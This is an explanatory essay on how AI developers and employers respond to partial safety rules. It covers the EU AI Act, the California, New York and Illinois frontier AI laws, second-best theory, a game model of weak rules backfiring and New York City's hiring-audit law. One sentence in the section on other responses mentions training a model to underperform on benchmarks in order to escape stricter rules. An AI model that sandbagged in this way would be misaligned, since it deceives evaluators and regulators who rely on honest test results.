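# How AI developers adapt to piecemeal safety rules, and whether incremental regulation defeats its purpose

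## Piecemeal AI safety rules and how companies can respond to them

AI safety law is the set of legal duties meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The European Union and the United States have adopted it in pieces. One statute requires companies to report accidents, another requires them to publish a safety plan, and each applies only to some companies or some models. A piecemeal rule is a legal duty that covers only part of the activity that creates a risk, and that lawmakers adopt expecting that more may follow. In the opening findings of their 2025 law on the most powerful models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

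Lawmakers have reasons to go step by step, since evidence about the dangers is incomplete and a narrow bill can pass where a broad one fails. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues in the think tank's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed prescriptions can follow. The opposing worry is that companies will adapt. When a rule covers only part of an activity, a company that can shift its work to the uncovered part may satisfy the law without reducing the danger.

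### The main laws

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI products by risk. It also regulates general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, all providers of these models must have technical documentation and a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Under the Act's timetable, these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

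California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It applies to frontier developers, companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and report "critical safety incidents", a short list of grave events, to the state within 15 days. A "large" frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The statute ties catastrophic risk to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own use of models, including unreleased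 ones.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026. Cooley describes the amended version as close to California's law. The Act requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the text of one section of the Act, also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that Attorney General Letitia James had announced an enforcement team and that registration had opened.

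Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

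### Training compute, rules and standards

In all four of these laws, the trigger (the fact that makes the law apply) depends at least partly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The total doesn't depend on the computer's speed. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^26 operations, which is enough to make its developer a frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at a tenth of that level, 10^25 operations. Its developer then has the heavier set of duties.

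Compute is an attractive trigger for safety rules because developers can estimate it before training begins. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, aiming for tests that developers can apply early, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but it measures the size of a training effort and only indirectly its danger.

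A compute threshold is also a clear example of what lawyers call a rule. In his 1992 article *Rules versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A rule fixes in advance what the law requires, such as 10^26 operations or 15 days. A standard states an aim, and a judge or regulator decides later what it requires in a particular case. The first version of the RAISE Act included a standard, prohibiting the release of a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to *California's SB 53* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. There is no numerical test for whether a risk is unreasonable, so it has to be argued in each case.

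Kaplow argues that rules take more work to write, because lawmakers must gather the information beforehand, while standards take more work to apply, because each company and court must work out what they mean. Rules therefore work better when the same situation comes up often, and standards work better when cases are few and varied. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the models differ a good deal, so by this reasoning there is a reasonable case for standards. New York moved away from a standard when the amending text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the whole article containing the "unreasonable risk" ban and replaced it with transparency and reporting duties.

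The choice affects how companies adapt. A developer that wants to stay outside SB 53 can plan a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations and be confident that the law won't apply. Planning a release to be almost but not quite unreasonable would be much harder.

### Avoision

Conduct that obeys the letter of a law while working against its purpose is called "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues the forms it might take under the EU AI Act. The paper counts a strategy as avoision only if it breaks no law, runs against the law's intent and makes economic sense. The last test is easy to meet. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, while the heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A company facing both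 has a motive to comply with the wording and spend as little as possible on the rest.

Yew and colleagues sort the strategies into three tiers, according to how much of the law the company escapes.

**Leaving the law's scope.** When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce mutations instead. The resulting crops had similar qualities but were not "genetically modified" in the legal sense. An AI company might similarly add a human reviewer to a system and argue that the product no longer acts with any autonomy. But people tend to over-rely on AI advice, so the reviewer may pass the system's errors along. The company might also run its models abroad and send only a human's decision, based on their output, into the EU.

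**Fitting an exemption.** Japan killed about 330 whales a year under the International Whaling Commission's exemption for scientific research. The AI Act exempts systems that companies develop and use solely for research, and it relieves many open-source models of some or all duties. A company could label commercial work as research and later use the results in products. It could also release a model it calls open while withholding the documentation or safety tools that others would need to use it.

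**Moving to a lighter category.** Chrysler designed a small 2001 vehicle so that American regulators would class it as a "light truck", which faced easier environmental requirements than a "passenger car". The AI Act has many similar category boundaries. For example, it treats AI for education as high-risk, but a company that sells a general-purpose model that can teach, among many other uses, may face fewer requirements even if schools use it about as much. Keeping a model below a compute threshold also belongs in this tier.

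Whether any of these moves defies a law's purpose depends on how one reads that purpose. The seed producers acted in line with the EU's purpose if its concern was the technique of genetic modification, but not if its concern was the traits of the crops. Yew and colleagues say only that the practice was "perhaps" contrary to the regulation's intent.

Their account of AI companies is also mostly hypothesis. Because the AI Act was still new, they found little documented avoision under it and relied on precedents from other fields. No court had interpreted the Act, so courts may reject some of the strategies, as they did in several of the precedents. Google argued that Illinois's biometric privacy law could not apply to processing on remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.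 American defendants also lost when they stretched patent law's "experimental use" exemption to cover work that raised revenue. The taxonomy is most useful as a list of places for regulators to look.

### Other responses

Avoision is one option among several, and full compliance is probably the least studied. It can also be the least informative, because a company can comply perfectly with a law that mostly requires what it already does and change very little. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and CSIS concluded that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

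A company that complies only on paper accepts that the rule applies and produces the required document or audit, but without the substance behind it. This is usually called audit-washing. Yew and colleagues point to an experiment by Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that one can build a system to search for a measure of fairness that justifies a given decision, even when the decision could count as unfair. A law that lets companies choose their own measure encourages audit-washing.

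A company can also break the law openly and pay the fine. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for counting as large, that is 0.2% of revenue, and the share shrinks as the company grows. Bad publicity and repeated violations make breaking the law more damaging, but the fine alone may not deter much. Companies can also break rules secretly. Volkswagen fitted cars with "defeat devices" that lowered emissions during official tests, and Yew and colleagues see a parallel in training a model to underperform on the benchmarks that would place it in a stricter category.

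Relocation means moving the activity, or the company, to a place with less strict laws. It works best against rules that depend on where the work is done. EU copyright law may be one example, since it is unclear whether it covers training done outside the EU. Relocation works less well when a developer would have to give up customers to escape the law. The AI Act's main provisions apply to products offered in the EU, and the New York and Illinois laws cover anyone who deploys or operates a frontier model even partly within the state.

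Companies can lobby to change a rule's text before or after it becomes law. Yew and colleagues leave lobbying out of their taxonomy but mention Workday, which makes software that helps employers recruit. Workday has proposed that AI laws cover only systems that are a "controlling" factor in a decision, which would let it argue that its own products aren't covered. Earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside audits, but CSIS reports that legislators removed the requirement from both bills as they advanced amid industry opposition. Only Illinois kept such a requirement.

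### What it means for a rule to defeat its purpose

Critics of incremental regulation often say that a partial rule defeats its own purpose. This can mean four different outcomes, which simple arithmetic helps distinguish. Suppose an activity causes 100 units of harm a year, and a new rule covers the part that causes 60 of them.

The rule has *no effect* if companies already do what it requires or if they ignore it, and the harm stays at 100. *Leakage* occurs when the activity moves into a form or place the rule does not cover. If the rule removes 40 units of harm from the covered part and 25 reappear elsewhere, the total falls only to 85, so looking at the covered part alone would overstate the benefit. The rule *backfires* when it leads to more harm than there would have been without it. For example, if 55 units reappear because the uncovered form is more dangerous, the total rises to 115.

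*Blocking* means comparing the weak law with the stronger one that legislators would have passed in its place. If the stronger law would have cut the harm to 50, a result of 85 is a failure by that comparison, even though it is better than having no rule. Blocking can happen when one law legally overrides others. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, and a safety group objected that the plan did too little about advanced AI. Blocking can also happen through complacency. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's stricter predecessor to SB 53, in 2024, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later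 he signed SB 53, whose scope also depends on model size. Of the four outcomes, blocking is the hardest to prove, because nobody can observe the law that did not pass.

To tell which outcome a given rule produced, one has to ask four questions about it:

1. What was the rule for?
2. What triggers it?
3. How did companies respond?
4. What became of the aim?

A safety rule often has more than one purpose, and whether a company's response defeats that purpose can depend on which one a reader chooses. SB 53's findings state that the law is intended to create more transparency and that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. A developer that publishes a candid account of a serious risk but does little about it has provided transparency without taking due care.

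## When a partial rule does more harm than no rule

The most serious objection to piecemeal regulation is that it can backfire. Economists have studied a general version of this problem since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the second best. They showed that when a system has several faults and one cannot be removed, removing another may not improve the whole.

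### The theory of the second best

Economists can list the conditions under which a market economy makes the best use of its resources. One is that no tax or monopoly distorts any price. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that when a government cannot meet one of these conditions, meeting all the others is not, in general, the best policy, because the best settings for everything else usually change too.

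Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, retells the example from the original article. A small country makes one good and imports two others. Suppose one of the imports is sugar, with a tariff the government cannot change. The tariff makes people buy too little sugar and too much of the domestic good. What tariff should the government put on the other import?

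If sugar had no tariff, the answer would be zero. With the sugar tariff in place, the answer depends on how the goods interact:

- If people use the second import together with sugar, as they do coffee, the government should subsidise it, because cheaper coffee raises sugar purchases towards the right level.
- If the second import can replace both sugar and the domestic good, the best tariff is above zero but below the tariff on sugar. Removing it completely would draw too many buyers away from sugar.
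- If people use the second import together with the domestic good, its tariff should be higher than sugar's, to discourage a good that people already buy too much of.

Lipsey also gives a formula for the welfare of consumers who divide their spending equally among the three goods. If the tariff on sugar is 100%, welfare under this formula is highest when the tariff on the second import is 33%. Raising that tariff from zero to 33% makes consumers better off, even though it adds a second distortion.

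*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2020) extends this reasoning beyond economics. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's summary, it needs only a list of features that can vary and a measure of how desirable each combination is. Safety rules fit that description. Suppose a law makes the developers of commercial chatbots block a hazardous use, but does not cover a downloadable model with no safeguards. The law's effect then depends on the uncovered model, because users can switch to it from the chatbots.

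The theorem shows that partial reforms aren't guaranteed to improve things, but it doesn't show how often they go wrong, so we can't conclude from it that they usually fail. It also doesn't apply where the parts of a system don't affect each other, although Lipsey says he knows of few proven cases of that in real economies. He advises continuing to make piecemeal improvements, but judging each one in its context. He thinks this works best for limited goals, such as cutting a pollutant by a given amount at the lowest cost, where people can measure the result and roughly estimate the side effects.

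The economist Yew-Kwang Ng went further in 1977 and argued for following the ideal rule wherever possible. A government that doesn't know the direction of the interactions can only guess which way to depart from the ideal. Ng assumed that each further step away from the ideal does more damage than the last, so a wrong guess would lose more than a right guess would gain. Lipsey replied that this assumption fails for large distortions even in his simple tariff example, and he returned to the dispute in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012). Neither position supports a general presumption against partial rules, so anyone who predicts that a particular rule will backfire has to identify the interaction that would cause it.

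### How much leakage it takes

The simplest such interaction is leakage. A calculation with invented numbers shows when it is enough to make a rule backfire. Suppose an activity causes 1 unit of harm for each unit of activity, and a rule cuts this to 0.6 wherever it applies. A share L of the activity moves to an uncovered form, which causes harm k per unit. The average harm is then

0.6(1 − L) + kL.

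If the uncovered form is as harmful as the original activity, k is 1 and the total harm is 0.6 + 0.4L. That is 0.6 with no leakage, 0.8 if half the activity leaks, and 1 if all of it leaks, the same as before the rule. Leakage makes the rule less effective, but in this case the rule never increases total harm.

If k is 1.4, the total is 0.6 + 0.8L, which exceeds 1 when L exceeds 0.5. In general, the rule backfires when L is greater than 0.4 ÷ (k − 0.6). If the uncovered form is 10% worse than the original, the rule backfires when more than 80% of the activity leaks, and if it is twice as bad, the threshold falls to about 29%.

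Leakage alone therefore only weakens a rule. For the rule to backfire, the uncovered form must do more harm than the activity it replaces, either because each use is more dangerous or because people do more of it. If the uncovered form is cheaper and people do 40% more of it, k is 1.4 even if each use is no more dangerous than before.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that AI laws based on risk categories push harm into less visible areas, "sometimes with greater intensity and less accountability". In the calculation, this means that k is above 1. The claim is plausible, since a developer that leaves a law's scope may also escape its reporting duties and inspections. But Paz offers no data or model, and supporting the claim would require estimates of both k and L. Both are hard to estimate because the activity has moved to where the law no longer requires anyone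 to report it.

### A game between two developers

A rule can also backfire when no activity leaves its scope. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe how this could happen when two companies build a product in turn. The first, the "generalist", makes a general-purpose model. The second, the "specialist", adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In the simplest version of their game, safety is a single number, and events happen in this order:

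1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and chooses its safety level, g.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can raise its safety to a final level, s.
5. The product goes on sale and the companies share the revenue.

Either company can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. Revenue rises with the final level of safety, so the game assumes that buyers value safety and pay for it. The cost of safety rises with the square of the amount a company adds, which means that each further improvement costs more than the last. With the simplest numbers, and with the generalist receiving a share d of the revenue, the profits are:

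- generalist: d × s − g²
- specialist: (1 − d) × s − (s − g)²

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation. Each company adds safety until the next small improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue, which happens after it has added 0.25. The final safety level is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the level it was already reaching. The specialist must now reach 0.49 whatever model it receives, so the generalist can spend nothing on safety and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist will still take part, because its half of the revenue is 0.245 and its costs are 0.240. The generalist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the final safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

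This strategy benefits the generalist only because the floor guarantees that the specialist will make up any shortfall in safety. Without the floor, a specialist that received a model with no safety work would add only its usual 0.25, and the generalist's share of the revenue would fall to 0.125.

The table applies the formulas of Laufer and colleagues to several floors, with the revenue split held at one half.

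| Floor | Generalist's safety level | Final safety level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 on the specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 on the generalist and 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

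A very low floor has no effect, because the generalist would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 make the product less safe, and the lowest of them reduce safety the most, by up to a quarter. A floor at or above the unregulated level of 0.5 keeps the product at least as safe as before, as long as the companies stay in the market.

Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the floor. If the companies choose the split that maximizes their combined profit, a floor of 0.49 leads them to give the generalist about 88% of the revenue. The generalist then does half the safety work, the specialist earns nothing, and safety again falls to 0.49. The researchers prove that in every game of this form, unless one company takes all the revenue, some floor on the specialist below the unregulated level will reduce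 safety. The range of harmful floors widens as the generalist's share grows.

They also simulated 49,686 games in which companies could invest in performance as well as safety. Rules again backfired when they fell mostly on the specialist and set the safety floor just below the unregulated level.

### Why stricter rules can benefit both companies

The last row of the table shows the other main result. With floors of 0.5 on the generalist and 1 on the specialist, the product is twice as safe as without regulation, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

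This is possible because each company's safety work also benefits the other. When both have added 0.25, a company that adds another 0.01 spends about 0.005 and gets about the same amount back in revenue, so it has no reason to go on. But its partner also receives 0.005 at no cost, so both would gain if both did more. They could agree to do so, but the specialist moves last, and once the generalist has paid for its share of the work, the specialist does better by cutting back. The generalist can foresee this and has no reason to trust the agreement.

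A legal floor on each company makes the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind where both companies share the revenue, setting both floors slightly above the levels the companies would choose without regulation increases safety and both companies' profits. They suggest this may help explain why technology companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry.

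In the table, a floor of 1 on the specialist alone produces as much safety as floors on both companies. The floor on the generalist changes how the companies divide the cost. Without it, the generalist does the least work that will keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. Any extra cost would then make the specialist withdraw. Very strict rules can also end production. With an equal split, the companies abandon the product if the specialist's floor is above 2.

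### What the result depends on

In the journal version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (2026), the researchers caution that their results show what can happen in a simplified game and are not observations of current policy. Laufer likewise wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the model "is not a measure of any existing law". Whether the model describes a real market depends mainly on whether buyers pay for safety, how well the regulator enforces the floor, and how the companies pay each other.

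**Buyers pay for safety.** The generalist can cut its safety work only if it was already doing some, and in the game it does some because safer products earn more. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in preventing many AI harms, because those harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or fall on third parties. If buyers paid nothing for safety, neither company would spend money on it without a rule, so a floor would have no safety spending to reduce. The backfiring effect is therefore more of a concern for everyday faults that customers notice, such as bad advice from a chatbot, than for catastrophic risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

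The game assumes that the regulator enforces the safety floor perfectly, with strict penalties and a safety level it can observe. Real regulators often have neither, and California's capped fines are small for a large developer. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models whether companies delete data from their AI systems when the law requires it. In that model, audits cost money and sometimes miss violations, so a company weighs the expected fine against the cost of complying. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), the regulator can decide not to enforce the rules.

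A small extension of the example suggests that weak enforcement only partly prevents the backfire, even though a generalist that doubts the specialist will comply has less reason to rely on it. Suppose the specialist obeys the 0.49 floor half the time and otherwise adds its usual 0.25, and the generalist has to invest before it knows which will happen. The generalist's best choice is then 0.125, half of what it would invest without regulation. The final level is 0.49 if the specialist complies and 0.375 if it doesn't, for an average of about 0.43, which is worse than with perfect enforcement. If nobody expected the specialist to comply at all, the generalist would go back to 0.25 and the rule would have no effect. In this example, the rule does the most harm when the generalist overestimates how likely the specialist is to comply.

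**The companies agree on the split in advance.** *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies several competing companies and finds no backfire. Two differences from the earlier game seem to explain this.

The two models differ first in how companies respond to each other's work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so any cut by the generalist lowers the final level. In Tsoy's model, each downstream company has a safety target and makes up whatever is missing. If the target is equivalent to 100 units of safety data, the company adds 40 when the provider supplies 60, and 70 when the provider supplies 30. A legal minimum of 90 for the total changes nothing, because the company would reach 100 anyway.

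The second difference is that Tsoy's provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards. If a floor of 120 forces the downstream companies to do more, a model with more safety work already built in saves them money, and the provider can charge for that saving. A strong floor therefore gives the provider a reason to invest at least as much as before, the opposite of its incentive in the earlier game.

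Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so this model does not test whether the result holds with imperfect enforcement or catastrophic risks. It does show that rules on downstream companies do not always backfire. The two models give different results for floors slightly below what the market would provide. In both, a floor above that level increases safety, unless it is so strict that companies leave the market.

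*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) also finds that a policy's effect depends on its setting, though it studies how much consumers gain from AI products rather than how safe the products are. In its model, policies that increase price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation costs are high, while computing subsidies help only when those costs are low. As computing gets cheaper, subsidies can start to help consumers and policies that increase price competition can stop doing so.

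**The rule sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist alone.** Current laws on frontier AI mostly don't fit this description. The California, New York and Illinois laws apply to generalists, and the EU's AI Act covers both generalists and specialists. The state laws also don't set a minimum level of safety for specialists that a generalist could count on. A law that set a modest technical standard for AI in one use, such as medicine or hiring, and left the underlying models alone would be much closer to the case where regulation backfires. Such a law would also make the generalist richer, giving it a reason to defend the weak rule against a stronger one.

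A strong floor can become a weak one if it stays the same while technology improves. In the original example, with revenue split equally, a floor of 0.8 on the specialist raises safety from 0.5 to 0.8. Now suppose better research methods halve the cost of safety work for both companies. Without a rule, safety would reach 1. With the old floor in force, the generalist does better by leaving the work to the specialist, and safety is only 0.8. The specialist complies fully before and after the change, so a regulator that checked only for compliance would not notice that the rule had begun to do harm.

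## New York City's hiring-algorithm audits: companies that decide for themselves whether they are covered

Checking for compliance is harder still when the regulator doesn't know which companies a rule covers. New York City has had this problem since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. The law requires employers to test certain hiring software for racial and gender bias and publish the results. It was the first law to require such audits for commercial products.

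### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses statistics or AI to give applicants a score, classification or recommendation. A program that ranks résumés is a typical example. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), an employer that uses such a tool to screen people for hiring or promotion in the city must do three things:

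- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it;
- publish a summary of the results on its website;
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses.

The bias audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. In an example from the city's implementing rule, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). Dividing the second rate by the first gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84. The auditor does the same for men and women and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

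Local Law 144 sets no minimum for these ratios. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it, although the employer might face a claim under other discrimination laws. Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

The law relies mainly on publicity. According to the theory described in *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), job seekers would use the published results to make informed choices, and employers and software vendors would respond by moving to fairer tools. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum at $547,500 a year.

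### How an employer can conclude that the law does not apply

The statute covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. A rule from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving the output more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

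The law can therefore cover the same software at one company but not at another. The table shows how the rule's wording would apply to four hypothetical employers using the same résumé-scoring tool.

| How the employer uses the score | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below a cut-off and considers nothing else | Yes |
| Score 50%, recruiter's rating 30%, experience 20% | Yes |
| Score 40%, recruiter's rating 40%, experience 20% | No |
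| Lets a low score override a recruiter's recommendation | Yes |

The law does not cover the third employer because the tool's score counts no more than the recruiter's rating, but the score may still decide who gets an interview. Suppose the recruiter rates nearly everyone between 7 and 8 out of 10, while the tool's scores run from 1 to 10. The tool can then move an applicant's total by up to 3.6 points and the recruiter by only 0.4, even though both have a weight of 40%.

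This is a simple way of leaving a law's scope, the first tier in the taxonomy of avoision. The employer makes the decision itself, without having to change its software, get the department's approval, or tell anyone what it decided or why. An employer that adjusts its weights might be acting in good faith. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the exemption may encourage employers to rely less on automated scores, which could serve the law's purpose if the change is real, but an outsider can't tell whether it is real or only on paper.

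Some employers seem to have misread the rule in their own favour. Wright and colleagues found notices telling applicants that a company did not rely "solely" on automated tools. That isn't enough for an exemption, because sole reliance is only one of the three situations in which the rule applies.

### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students from a Cornell University course to act as job seekers and find out how many employers were complying. Most of the 391 employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for an audit report or a notice. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask what the searches had missed.

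They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice.

The data don't show that about 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use a hiring tool at all, or may use one in a way the rule exempts. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding an unfavourable audit. The students may also have missed some documents, and they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants because they didn't submit applications.

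Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." An outsider finds no evidence of compliance but can't call it a violation, because only the company knows whether the law applies. The study doesn't establish how many of the 391 employers had covered tools, so 18 audits could mean 90% compliance if 20 employers had them, or 6% if 300 did.

Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some of them may have been right. One other said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. With so few replies, we can't say how common either position was among employers that didn't answer.

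### Why staying silent can be the safer choice

Publishing an audit gives evidence to potential plaintiffs, while an employer that doesn't publish one risks a city fine only if someone can show that the law covered its tool.

Wright and colleagues found signs that this discretion affects what employers publish. Almost all of the impact ratios in the reports they collected were above 0.8. But in a companion study by Lara Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Before the study by Wright and colleagues began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in the city. They left this employer out of their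 count.

A larger collection shows that employers do sometimes publish unfavourable results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues gathered every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports contained 116 separate audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

The two findings are compatible, because a full audit contains 23 ratios (2 for sex, 7 for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of them). If each ratio independently had a 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Selective publication is still plausible, but the high share of good ratios isn't strong evidence for it on its own, and the auditors' accounts of clients who withheld results are better evidence.

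### What the published audits leave out

Even a published audit may provide little evidence of whether an employer's hiring is fair. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool selects 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and another 100 applicants have no recorded race. If all of those 100 belonged to the group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on how many of them the tool selected.

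When the researchers applied this test to the published ratios, they found that 70% could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

Using the median causes a different problem. Suppose half the men and half the women score above it, so the audit reports a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of scorers, and most of them are men, the audit misses the disparity in who gets interviewed.

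Employers can also rely on audits that pool data from several companies using the same tool, so readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. When there isn't enough real data, the rule allows test data. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the scores don't show how the tool treats real people.

Some of these audits complied with the rule but revealed little about bias, so better compliance alone wouldn't fix them. Other shortcomings look more like violations. For example, the law requires employers to publish the date they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find it in 86% of the audits. They could detect the omission only because those employers had published audits.

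### How the city enforced the law

The department relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's then head told the City Council that it had received few complaints, was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for the job. She described its approach as "education-first".

A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying with the law, because a rejected applicant who never received a notice cannot tell whether a tool scored the application, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

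In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". State auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

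The department had also examined 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and public posting.

All 32 companies had already published bias audits. Timko and Schmidt explain that the names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. We therefore can't learn anything from the 17 problems about employers that published no audit. This selection also shows how enforcement can reward companies that publish nothing, because the department checked the companies that had at least tried to comply and left the others alone.

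The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Null compliance makes that claim hard to support or dispute. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, closer reviews of bias audits and more use of the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

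The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money, more staff and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

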